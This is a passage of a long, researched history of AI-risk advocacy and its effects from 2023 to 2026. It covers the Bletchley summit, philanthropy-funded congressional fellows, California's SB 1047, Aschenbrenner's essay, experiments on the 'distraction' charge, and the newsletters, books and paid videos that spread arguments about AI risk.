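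They could all sign because the statement did not commit them to anything. Hendrycks had left out any mention of a pause, a law or a treaty, so a chief executive who opposed the March letter could still support this one. The text was also short and easy to quote, and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, read it out in the European Parliament that September. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debate handles risk, lists the White House and 10 Downing Street among the other places where the subject came up that year.

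### The British summit and its institute

The United Kingdom acted sooner than most governments. In April 2023 it set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. In June Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, appointed Ian Hogarth to run it. Hogarth was an investor who had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Sunak also announced an international summit on AI safety. On 26 October he quoted the one-sentence statement in a speech and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. In the same speech he told people not to lose sleep over extinction and said his government would not rush to regulate.

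Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted a campaign group's sentence when he announced a new public body. This is about the most direct link between campaigning and policy in the record of 2023, but it does not show that the sentence caused the decision. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. The money for the taskforce came even earlier. The companies had access that no nonprofit had, and Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in a new industry. The statement probably helped him justify a policy he was already moving towards.

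The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Several companies agreed to let governments test their systems before release, though the commitment was voluntary. The United States announced its own AI safety institute that week.

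Before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, charities and campaigners wrote to Sunak to complain that he had left out the people whom AI already affected at work and in public services. Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. She argued that when a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, the harm is existential for him.

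### Philanthropy-funded fellows in Washington

Less than three weeks before the summit, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles*, a LessWrong post, describes the series he went on to write about AI safety nonprofits and their links to effective altruism.

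*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, described the placements that Bordelon had found. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people to work in government in this way.

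The critics Bordelon cited feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI early on. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

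Remco Zwetsloot, director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship, replied in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been "hands-off" from the beginning, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Fellows and their host offices decide what the fellows work on. One fellow had studied how to audit AI tools for equity, a subject close to the concerns of the AI ethics community, and another had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests. Zwetsloot argued that the country could not rely on companies alone to govern important technologies, and that government lacked the talent and independent expertise to play its part.

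Open Philanthropy gave $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, in 2022. Its website publishes the sum and lists all fifteen fellows with their hosts, so Lazzaro's description of the operation as covert does not fit. Ten of the fellows worked at think tanks and other organisations outside government, one joined a senator's office, one joined a Senate subcommittee and three joined federal agencies. The grant page also places the grant within Open Philanthropy's work on biosecurity and "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy therefore expected the programme to serve its own priorities, even if it gave no instructions.

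Zwetsloot's answer is less convincing about selection than about instructions, because a funder does not have to tell anyone what to think if the programme mainly attracts people who already share the funder's concerns. Horizon told the Examiner that it does not screen applicants for their views, and some fellows have published essays against the idea of an AI apocalypse. The Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

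It is harder to establish whether the fellows changed any policy. The Examiner found that one, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had worked on "supporting export controls" for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another, later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips, but his office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had played any part. Many national security hawks with no ties to effective altruism wanted the same controls. The evidence is better for RAND, a large research organisation whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, has long-standing links to the movement. Matheny is an interested party, but he named specific decisions. According to the Examiner, he told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analysis had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI.

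Horizon's defenders can also point out that it spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap when legislators lack independent experts. But comparing budgets has a limit, because fellows work on a senator's staff, while lobbyists have to ask that staff for a meeting.

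The AI ethics community also had people in government. Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, advised Lina Khan when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Like Horizon's appointments, theirs do not prove that any decision changed.

Reactions in the industry varied. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* quoted Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, who did not think that language models threatened humanity's existence and doubted that effective altruists could measure the good they did. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, rejected the idea that anyone had duped American officials. He said many of them had worked on AI long before effective altruists came to Washington. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported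 in December 2025 that the stories had bothered Open Philanthropy, which had recently hired more political communications staff and changed its name.

Horizon kept growing. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice to students, says successful applicants will join a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni.

By 2024, companies that disliked the new attention to extinction had also organised. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a report excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the one-sentence statement and once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now said he was not convinced that Congress had to crack down on it. The lobbying may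 have influenced him, or he may have been reassured by a year without a catastrophe.

### California's SB 1047

The two sides disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. In California, a bill's official sponsors are outside groups that help to develop it and campaign for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action.

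In its final form, the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, and to some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued violators, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

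Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Supporters argued that it required little more of companies than they had already promised in public. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and eight Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of separate rules in each state. Meta and many academics worried about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and alter, because developers cannot foresee how others will use them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, warned that making developers liable for those uses would discourage companies from sharing the models that universities depend on.

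That last objection had some force, but another popular one had less. Some investors told founders that they could go to prison if their models caused harm, when the early draft threatened prosecution only for lying to the state in sworn statements. Wiener removed that provision in August. He also dropped plans for a new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill.

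People on both sides had money at stake. Hendrycks had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the law. He gave up his equity after critics pointed this out. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in many AI companies, including Li's start-up, and later helped fund a network of super PACs.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised systems did as much damage. Supporters replied that only very large models were likely to have the capabilities the bill targeted. Newsom's reasoning is defensible, but he had also heard from some of the richest companies in his state, and nobody outside his office can tell how much each influenced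 him.

SB 1047 is strong evidence that an AI safety nonprofit could put its ideas into a detailed bill and win majorities for it. The opposing campaign arguably had influence too, since Wiener weakened the bill and Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, which required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but left out the liability rules that had caused most of the dispute.

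### "Situational Awareness" and rivalry with China

While California debated liability, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages. Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that April. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that a memo he had sent to the board about poor security had contributed to his dismissal.

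Aschenbrenner based his timeline on growth in computation, as Ajeya Cotra had, but he compared new models with older ones rather than with brains. He estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew roughly threefold a year, and that better algorithms contributed about as much again. Together, these made effective computation grow about tenfold a year, close to the rate that John Crox later calculated from Epoch AI's data. At that pace it would grow 10,000-fold between 2023 and 2027, though Aschenbrenner gave a range from a thousandfold to a millionfold. He estimated that a similar jump separated GPT-2, which he likened to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he likened to a clever high-school student. He argued that another such jump could plausibly produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher.

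Companies would then run millions of copies of that system and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Superintelligence would follow before the end of the 2020s and give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's argument about China depends on this short timeline. If AGI were three years away rather than thirty, research stolen from an American company in 2024 might be most of what China needed, and there would be little time to negotiate a treaty. He wanted laboratories to adopt military-grade security and to build their data centres in the United States or allied democracies. He expected the American government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. He thought a healthy lead over China would give the United States some months to work on making superintelligence safe.

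Like others of its kind, the forecast depended on a disputed step, since computation can grow 10,000-fold without producing a competent researcher. Schoolchildren are also a loose standard for AI systems, which are far better than children at some tasks and worse at others. One objection to the political argument was that the Chinese government would have more reason to race if it read that the United States planned to win a decisive military advantage. Tegmark argued that autumn that neither country could win such a contest, because neither knew how to control what it would be building. Aschenbrenner would reply that China was going to compete anyway. In 2024 there was little public evidence on whether its leaders were seriously pursuing superintelligence.

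Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm to bet on the future he described, so he stood to gain if others came to believe in it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The resemblance to the essay is obvious, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common, and American controls on chip exports to China dated from 2022. Aschenbrenner clearly gave national security hawks and AI safety researchers a forecast they could both use, although many of the researchers had hoped to slow AI down.

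### The charge of distraction

Researchers in the AI ethics community had objected to this line of thinking from the start. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and on 31 March 2023 its listed authors, among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, published a reply. They rejected the letter's picture of powerful digital minds as hype and traced it to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. They said this view ignored the harm AI companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking other people's data, releasing products that spread synthetic media, and concentrating power in few hands. They wanted laws that made companies disclose the data they used and held them accountable for what they built.

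The full argument is that legislators and journalists have limited attention, and extinction, though hypothetical, is dramatic enough to draw it away from harms that have known victims. On this view, companies benefit because warning about a godlike future product advertises its power, and because rules for future systems leave present ones alone. Talking about AI as an agent with its own aims also hides the role of the executives who decide what to build and where to use it. Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group described the effect on attention well when he told VentureBeat that, once someone treats the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks insignificant.

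*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews with specialists, recorded the worry about distraction before ChatGPT existed. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, cites similar statements from the Guardian, MIT Technology Review and Noema.

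Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the charge of distraction in the Intercept in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for slower development. She declined to guess whether they were sincere, but wrote that talk of extinction was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and that it came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also found the 2023 statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war far from reassuring, given how feebly governments work to prevent either.

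None of this is evidence about whether the danger is real, since a true warning can also distract people. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editors, makes the familiar point that the greater a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Some proposals would also address both camps' concerns. Outside audits, for example, could test a model for discrimination as well as for its usefulness to terrorists. Still, the distraction argument is mostly a claim about where attention and money go, and researchers can test part of it.

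### What the experiments found

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid surveys, and nobody took part twice.

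Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophe, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. The control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the catastrophe group should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

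The table shows the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers ran many tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
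| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

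In the second study, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce this. Judging by its unadjusted P value of 0.45, its estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large loss of concern among its participants is unlikely. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the participants in the second study were British, and all of them rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while participants in the third study rated every statement. Either difference might explain the gap.

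*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her wording fits the design better. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments cannot show what years of coverage do. More importantly, participants could rate every risk as very worrying, but a committee chair with time for four hearings has to choose between risks, as does an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget. If two of the four hearings go to extinction, discrimination may lose one even if every senator is as concerned about it as before. In the first two studies Hoes and Gilardi also asked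 participants to rank risks, which comes closer to a forced choice, but their test of the hypothesis relies on the ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reaches a similar conclusion. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention still unknown. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Surveys of officials do not resolve the uncertainty about institutions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares answers from 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT, the letters and much else came between the two rounds, so the comparison cannot isolate the letters' effect.

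*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, campaigners who fear extinction would do well to talk about present harms too, and some of the competition between them and those who focus on present harms is unnecessary.

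Both sides of the dispute over distraction can point to what governments did. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes and other present harms, so the long fight over catastrophic risk did not stop California from legislating on those harms. The critics have a better example in Britain, where the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias. But by then ministers were talking more about crime and national security than about extinction, and a change of priorities in Washington may have influenced them more than anything the AI safety community had written.

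## 2016 to 2026: newsletters, podcasts and video build an audience

In 2010, anyone who wanted to follow the argument about AI risk had to visit a forum and catch up on years of old posts. Newsletters and podcasts spared people that effort by delivering each new issue or episode to them. Some of the writers had started on the forums. Scott Alexander became known on LessWrong and began his own blog in 2013. In January 2021 he moved to Substack, which distributes newsletters and takes a share of what readers pay, and called his new blog Astral Codex Ten. Zvi Mowshowitz, also from LessWrong, wrote a weekly digest of COVID news during the pandemic and switched to AI news in early 2023.

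### Eight outlets and who pays for them

Jack Clark, a former Bloomberg reporter, has written the newsletter Import AI since 2016. He aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He was OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic, so he now reports on a field in which his own company competes. His tone is calm. *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026), an admiring essay by a reader, describes an issue in which he reported that AI systems could complete an average of 9.8 steps of a cyberattack, up from 1.7 eighteen months earlier, and simply explained what the measurement meant.

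Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, tends to ignore grand predictions from AI companies that are raising money and lobbying. He makes a partial exception for Clark because of Import AI. Anthropic therefore gains some credibility from the newsletter, even if Clark never slants an issue in the company's favour.

Dwarkesh Patel started his podcast in 2020 from a university dorm room in Texas, when he was 19 and bored with online classes. He emailed the economist Bryan Caplan, who became his first guest. According to Caplan's *My Dwarkesh Story*, which quotes a New York Times profile, an entrepreneur then sent Patel $10,000 to keep going for six months. Patel now lists Google and Labelbox as long-term sponsors in *Sponsor the podcast*. The podcast's earlier pitch to advertisers described its audience as 14.5% chief executives, 40.8% engineers and 24.3% researchers, with some overlap.

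Other outlets belong to institutions. Donors fund the Center for AI Safety's three publications, which have no advertising or paywall, according to the center's *CAIS Publications*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) publishes a policy newsletter. *a16z AI Policy Brief*, an entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, lists the firm's head of government affairs and chief legal officer among the newsletter's writers.

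| Outlet | Writer | Main source of money | Intended readers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import AI | Jack Clark, Anthropic | His job; optional subscriptions | People who want AI research explained | Weekly |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | Zvi Mowshowitz | Voluntary payments, consulting | People who want detail and will skip what they don't need | About five posts a week |
| Astral Codex Ten | Scott Alexander | Subscribers, though most posts are free | General readers | Several posts a week |
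| AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety staff | Donors | People with no technical background | About every three weeks in 2026 |
| Transformer | Journalists | Mainly Coefficient Giving | People who follow AI policy | Weekly briefing and features |
| Marcus on AI | Gary Marcus | Subscribers | General readers | Irregular, often several posts a week |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Dwarkesh Patel | Sponsors | Founders, engineers and researchers | About every 17 days |
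| a16z AI Policy Brief | Policy and legal staff | a16z | People who work on AI policy | Weekly |

Dated audience figures are scarce. Clark and Mowshowitz both describe their newsletters at length without giving a subscriber count, and Reletter sells its estimates. Caplan wrote in spring 2026 that Patel's podcast had "millions of subscribers". The analytics company CreatorDB (2026) said in September that his YouTube channel had passed a million. Both can be right if Caplan was adding up several platforms. MyPodcastData's *Dwarkesh Podcast* ranks the show tenth among technology podcasts on Spotify in the United States on 4 June 2026. A newsletter with far fewer readers could still matter more to policy if the right congressional aides were among them, but subscriber counts don't show who the readers are.

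### Reading long documents within the week

Newspapers usually report a long document's main finding and who objects to it, while newsletter writers often go through it point by point within days. In late May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI. By 3 June the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) had summarised its warnings about unemployment, autonomous weapons and concentrated power. It also passed on the observation that the Pope never mentions AGI, superintelligence or extinction, although a Vatican document had discussed them the year before. The Guardian and Politico stories it linked to were about AI companies' dealings with the Vatican.

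Clark does something similar for research papers. In *Import AI 473* he condensed a long RAND paper on superintelligence into one piece of advice, that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open.

Newsletter writers also read one another closely. In February 2026, Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists their points with Mowshowitz's replies beneath them. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that very capable AI may be close, but calls Amodei's earlier forecast about how much code AI would write "clearly wrong". He also complains that the two men said almost nothing about alignment.

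This circle of writers is small. Reletter's *Dwarkesh Podcast* lists a researcher from the AI Futures Project as an author of Patel's newsletter. The Center for AI Safety's piece on the encyclical drew on two other Substack writers, one of them an effective altruist who suspected that the Vatican had used AI to draft parts of the text. A claim can spread through such a group in a day, and a reader who sees it in four newsletters may mistake the repetition for four independent confirmations.

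In his description of Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz says that he works too quickly to check every fact. He invites complaints from anyone he has misrepresented and promises to correct the online version. Subscribers who read only the email will miss most of those corrections, though he sometimes repeats an important one in a later issue.

### Four accounts of one Apple paper

In June 2025, for example, a dispute arose over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers on "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers gave models puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, and *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better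 on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds failed completely. The researchers acknowledged that such puzzles test only a narrow range of reasoning.

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike their training data. Within days of the Apple paper's publication, he asked in his newsletter whether it was "a knockout blow". He repeated its finding that the models' performance collapsed on hard puzzles and connected this to his own earlier work. He also added a conclusion that was not in the paper, that language models are no direct route to an AGI that could transform society. He conceded that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs, but he said little about the puzzles on which reasoning had helped.

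The Guardian put "complete accuracy collapse" in the headline of its 9 June report and quoted Marcus, who called the paper "pretty devastating". The reporter mentioned the caveat about puzzles but summarised the results only for the easy and hardest ones, omitting the range in between where reasoning models did better.

Mowshowitz published his reply the next day, too late for that story. He accepted the experiments but objected to the title and the publicity. He pointed out that the models had to list every move instead of writing a short program, and that with enough discs the list would be longer than any answer they could give. He spent more of the post on the reaction to the paper than on its findings.

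His objection is partly right, because the limit on length explains the models' failures on larger puzzles. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves. At roughly ten tokens (fragments of words) per move, that is about 330,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. But they were already failing with eight to ten discs, which need between 255 and 1,023 moves and fit easily within the limit.

Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published a rebuttal of Apple's paper that listed Anthropic's Claude model as first author. He pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so failing them proved nothing. After the rebuttal spread widely, Lawsen told readers that he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes of its own. Marcus answered seven objections in a further post. By the end of the month, people who followed both newsletters could have learned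 more about the paper's strengths and weaknesses than people who read only one.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Books and videos reach people who would never subscribe to either newsletter. On 16 September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if a superintelligence is built with anything like present techniques and understanding, so governments must stop its development everywhere. Soares announced the book in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (Soares, 2025), where he hoped that public figures would begin to discuss the danger openly instead of in hushed tones.

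The campaign began inside the community. Soares asked LessWrong readers to order the book early, and Alexander passed on notices from its team to his subscribers, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an index of Astral Codex Ten posts. The team also collected endorsements from outsiders, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general. One commenter in *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a LessWrong discussion, wrote that the book's title makes strangers check whether the authors are cranks, and that well-known endorsers are the quickest way to reassure them.

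The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth for hardcovers. These ranks don't show how many copies it sold, because they also depend on how other books sold that week. In *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong reader noticed how few Amazon reviews the book had and wondered what the ranking meant. Before publication, supporters had heard that it had about 5,000 pre-orders. MIRI (2025) gave no sales figure in its year-end appeal to donors, but said producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

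MIRI says the interviews that followed received millions of views. It also says several members of Congress told its staff that the book had affected their thinking. This is weak evidence, because MIRI doesn't name them and politicians often say such things to be polite. MIRI's fundraising appeal sought $6 million, including a matching grant of $1.6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million and received the whole grant, but fell well short of its target, even after the most successful publicity in MIRI's history.

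For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less material itself and to help other people explain the danger to their own audiences.

### Paying other people to explain it

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has had far more views from videos it paid for or sponsored than from its own YouTube channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story, reports that the channel's videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

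Funding is more likely to get creators to discuss AI risk than to make them agree with their funders about it. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told a reporter that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship. The eight-week Frame Fellowship in Berkeley asked its creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

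In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved into a Berkeley conference centre for Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long programme with free lodging, partly funded by MIRI. They had to post one short video a day, on any subject, or leave. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that most of the videos drew few viewers. The most popular one about AI got more than 6 million views. In it, a science communicator debunked exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use rather than warning about extinction, and AI companies would have been glad to see it.

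The organisers insisted that nobody had to share their views, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and found none that argued against taking extinction seriously. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, worried that fellows would agree with their hosts because they thought the hosts were cool. Marc Andreessen of a16z dismissed the programme as a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", although his own firm had just finished an eight-week course for content creators. The charge has some basis, because the money came from an organisation with a cause and viewers of a comic video would rarely know it, though MIRI did not hide its support. One of the camp's mentors, the video essayist CJ the X, suspected that the programme would reach only people who already agreed with its founders, because it offered no moral argument against anyone in particular.

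### The price of a minute's attention

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, tried to measure value for money. GiveWell ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, and the authors wanted similar figures for YouTube channels about AI safety. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

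*Qa* rates the audience, counting a random person as 1 and an influential person as more. *Qf* rates how well the video conveys an important idea, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the evaluator agrees with the message. Dividing the adjusted minutes by the cost, including unpaid working time, gave 150 to 300 per dollar for good channels. YouTube advertising buys about 8 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl commercial slightly fewer.

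The comparison favors the channels because their minutes are adjusted by the ratings and the advertising minutes are not. Miles's videos had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes at an estimated cost of $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, which is four times the figure for advertising. His audience rating of 12, which he got because people in the field kept naming him first, would raise the score to about 380 if the other two ratings were 1. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the evaluators' opinion of who was watching. They said that the ratings were subjective and invited readers to enter their own.

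The data had problems too. One creator they had scored at 18 recalculated his score as 389 after correcting his viewing figures and counting only the four weeks of work funded by a grant. Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data but insisted on counting thirteen weeks, arguing that unpaid work also has a cost. The same creator noticed that they had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which had about 1 million views, with the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel.

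*Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* raised a more basic objection, that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. Funders and organisers have used that measure anyway. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a paid three-month course for twenty creators, and called this "attention arbitrage".

### Whether to lead with extinction

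The people who make this material disagree about what it should say, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* divides them into two camps. Incrementalists want a moderate message that keeps them on good terms with academics, companies and officials. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious phrasing and might respond to hearing the worst stated plainly. Alexander observed that each side sincerely believes its own message and also happens to think it is better public relations.

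Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, bluntly tells strangers in bars and taxis that he thinks everyone might die, and says they want to hear more. Other creators start with different topics. Janet Oganah, for example, mostly talks about AI and jobs on TikTok, where her audience is about 70% women and includes many viewers in Africa and its diaspora.

The best test so far supports Oganah's approach, at least for getting people to act. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab reported a randomised, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index is relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter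 of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

This fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, who also found that people responded to messages about jobs and relationships. It also fits the Seismic Foundation's research, in which the public ranked extinction below both. But although job losses are among the most common worries about AI, they did much less than environmental harm to move British participants to act.

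The trial also cannot show what happens to people who hear a message for years, as the most committed activists have, because its participants read a message only once. Campaigners also address legislators. ControlAI talks to them directly about extinction, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. A campaigner could reasonably use one message for a member of parliament and another for voters, as long as both were true. Campaigners who believe that extinction is the most likely outcome would object that talking mainly about electricity bills misleads people about why they are campaigning, and the trial cannot settle that objection.

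### Whether alarm sells

A common complaint is that subscriptions reward alarm. A writer who depends on paying readers has to give them a reason to open the next email, and a warning that things are getting worse is a good one. Krugman explains in *A Newsletter Update* that Substack ranks newsletters within each subject by paying subscribers, so a writer who gains them also becomes easier to find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology.

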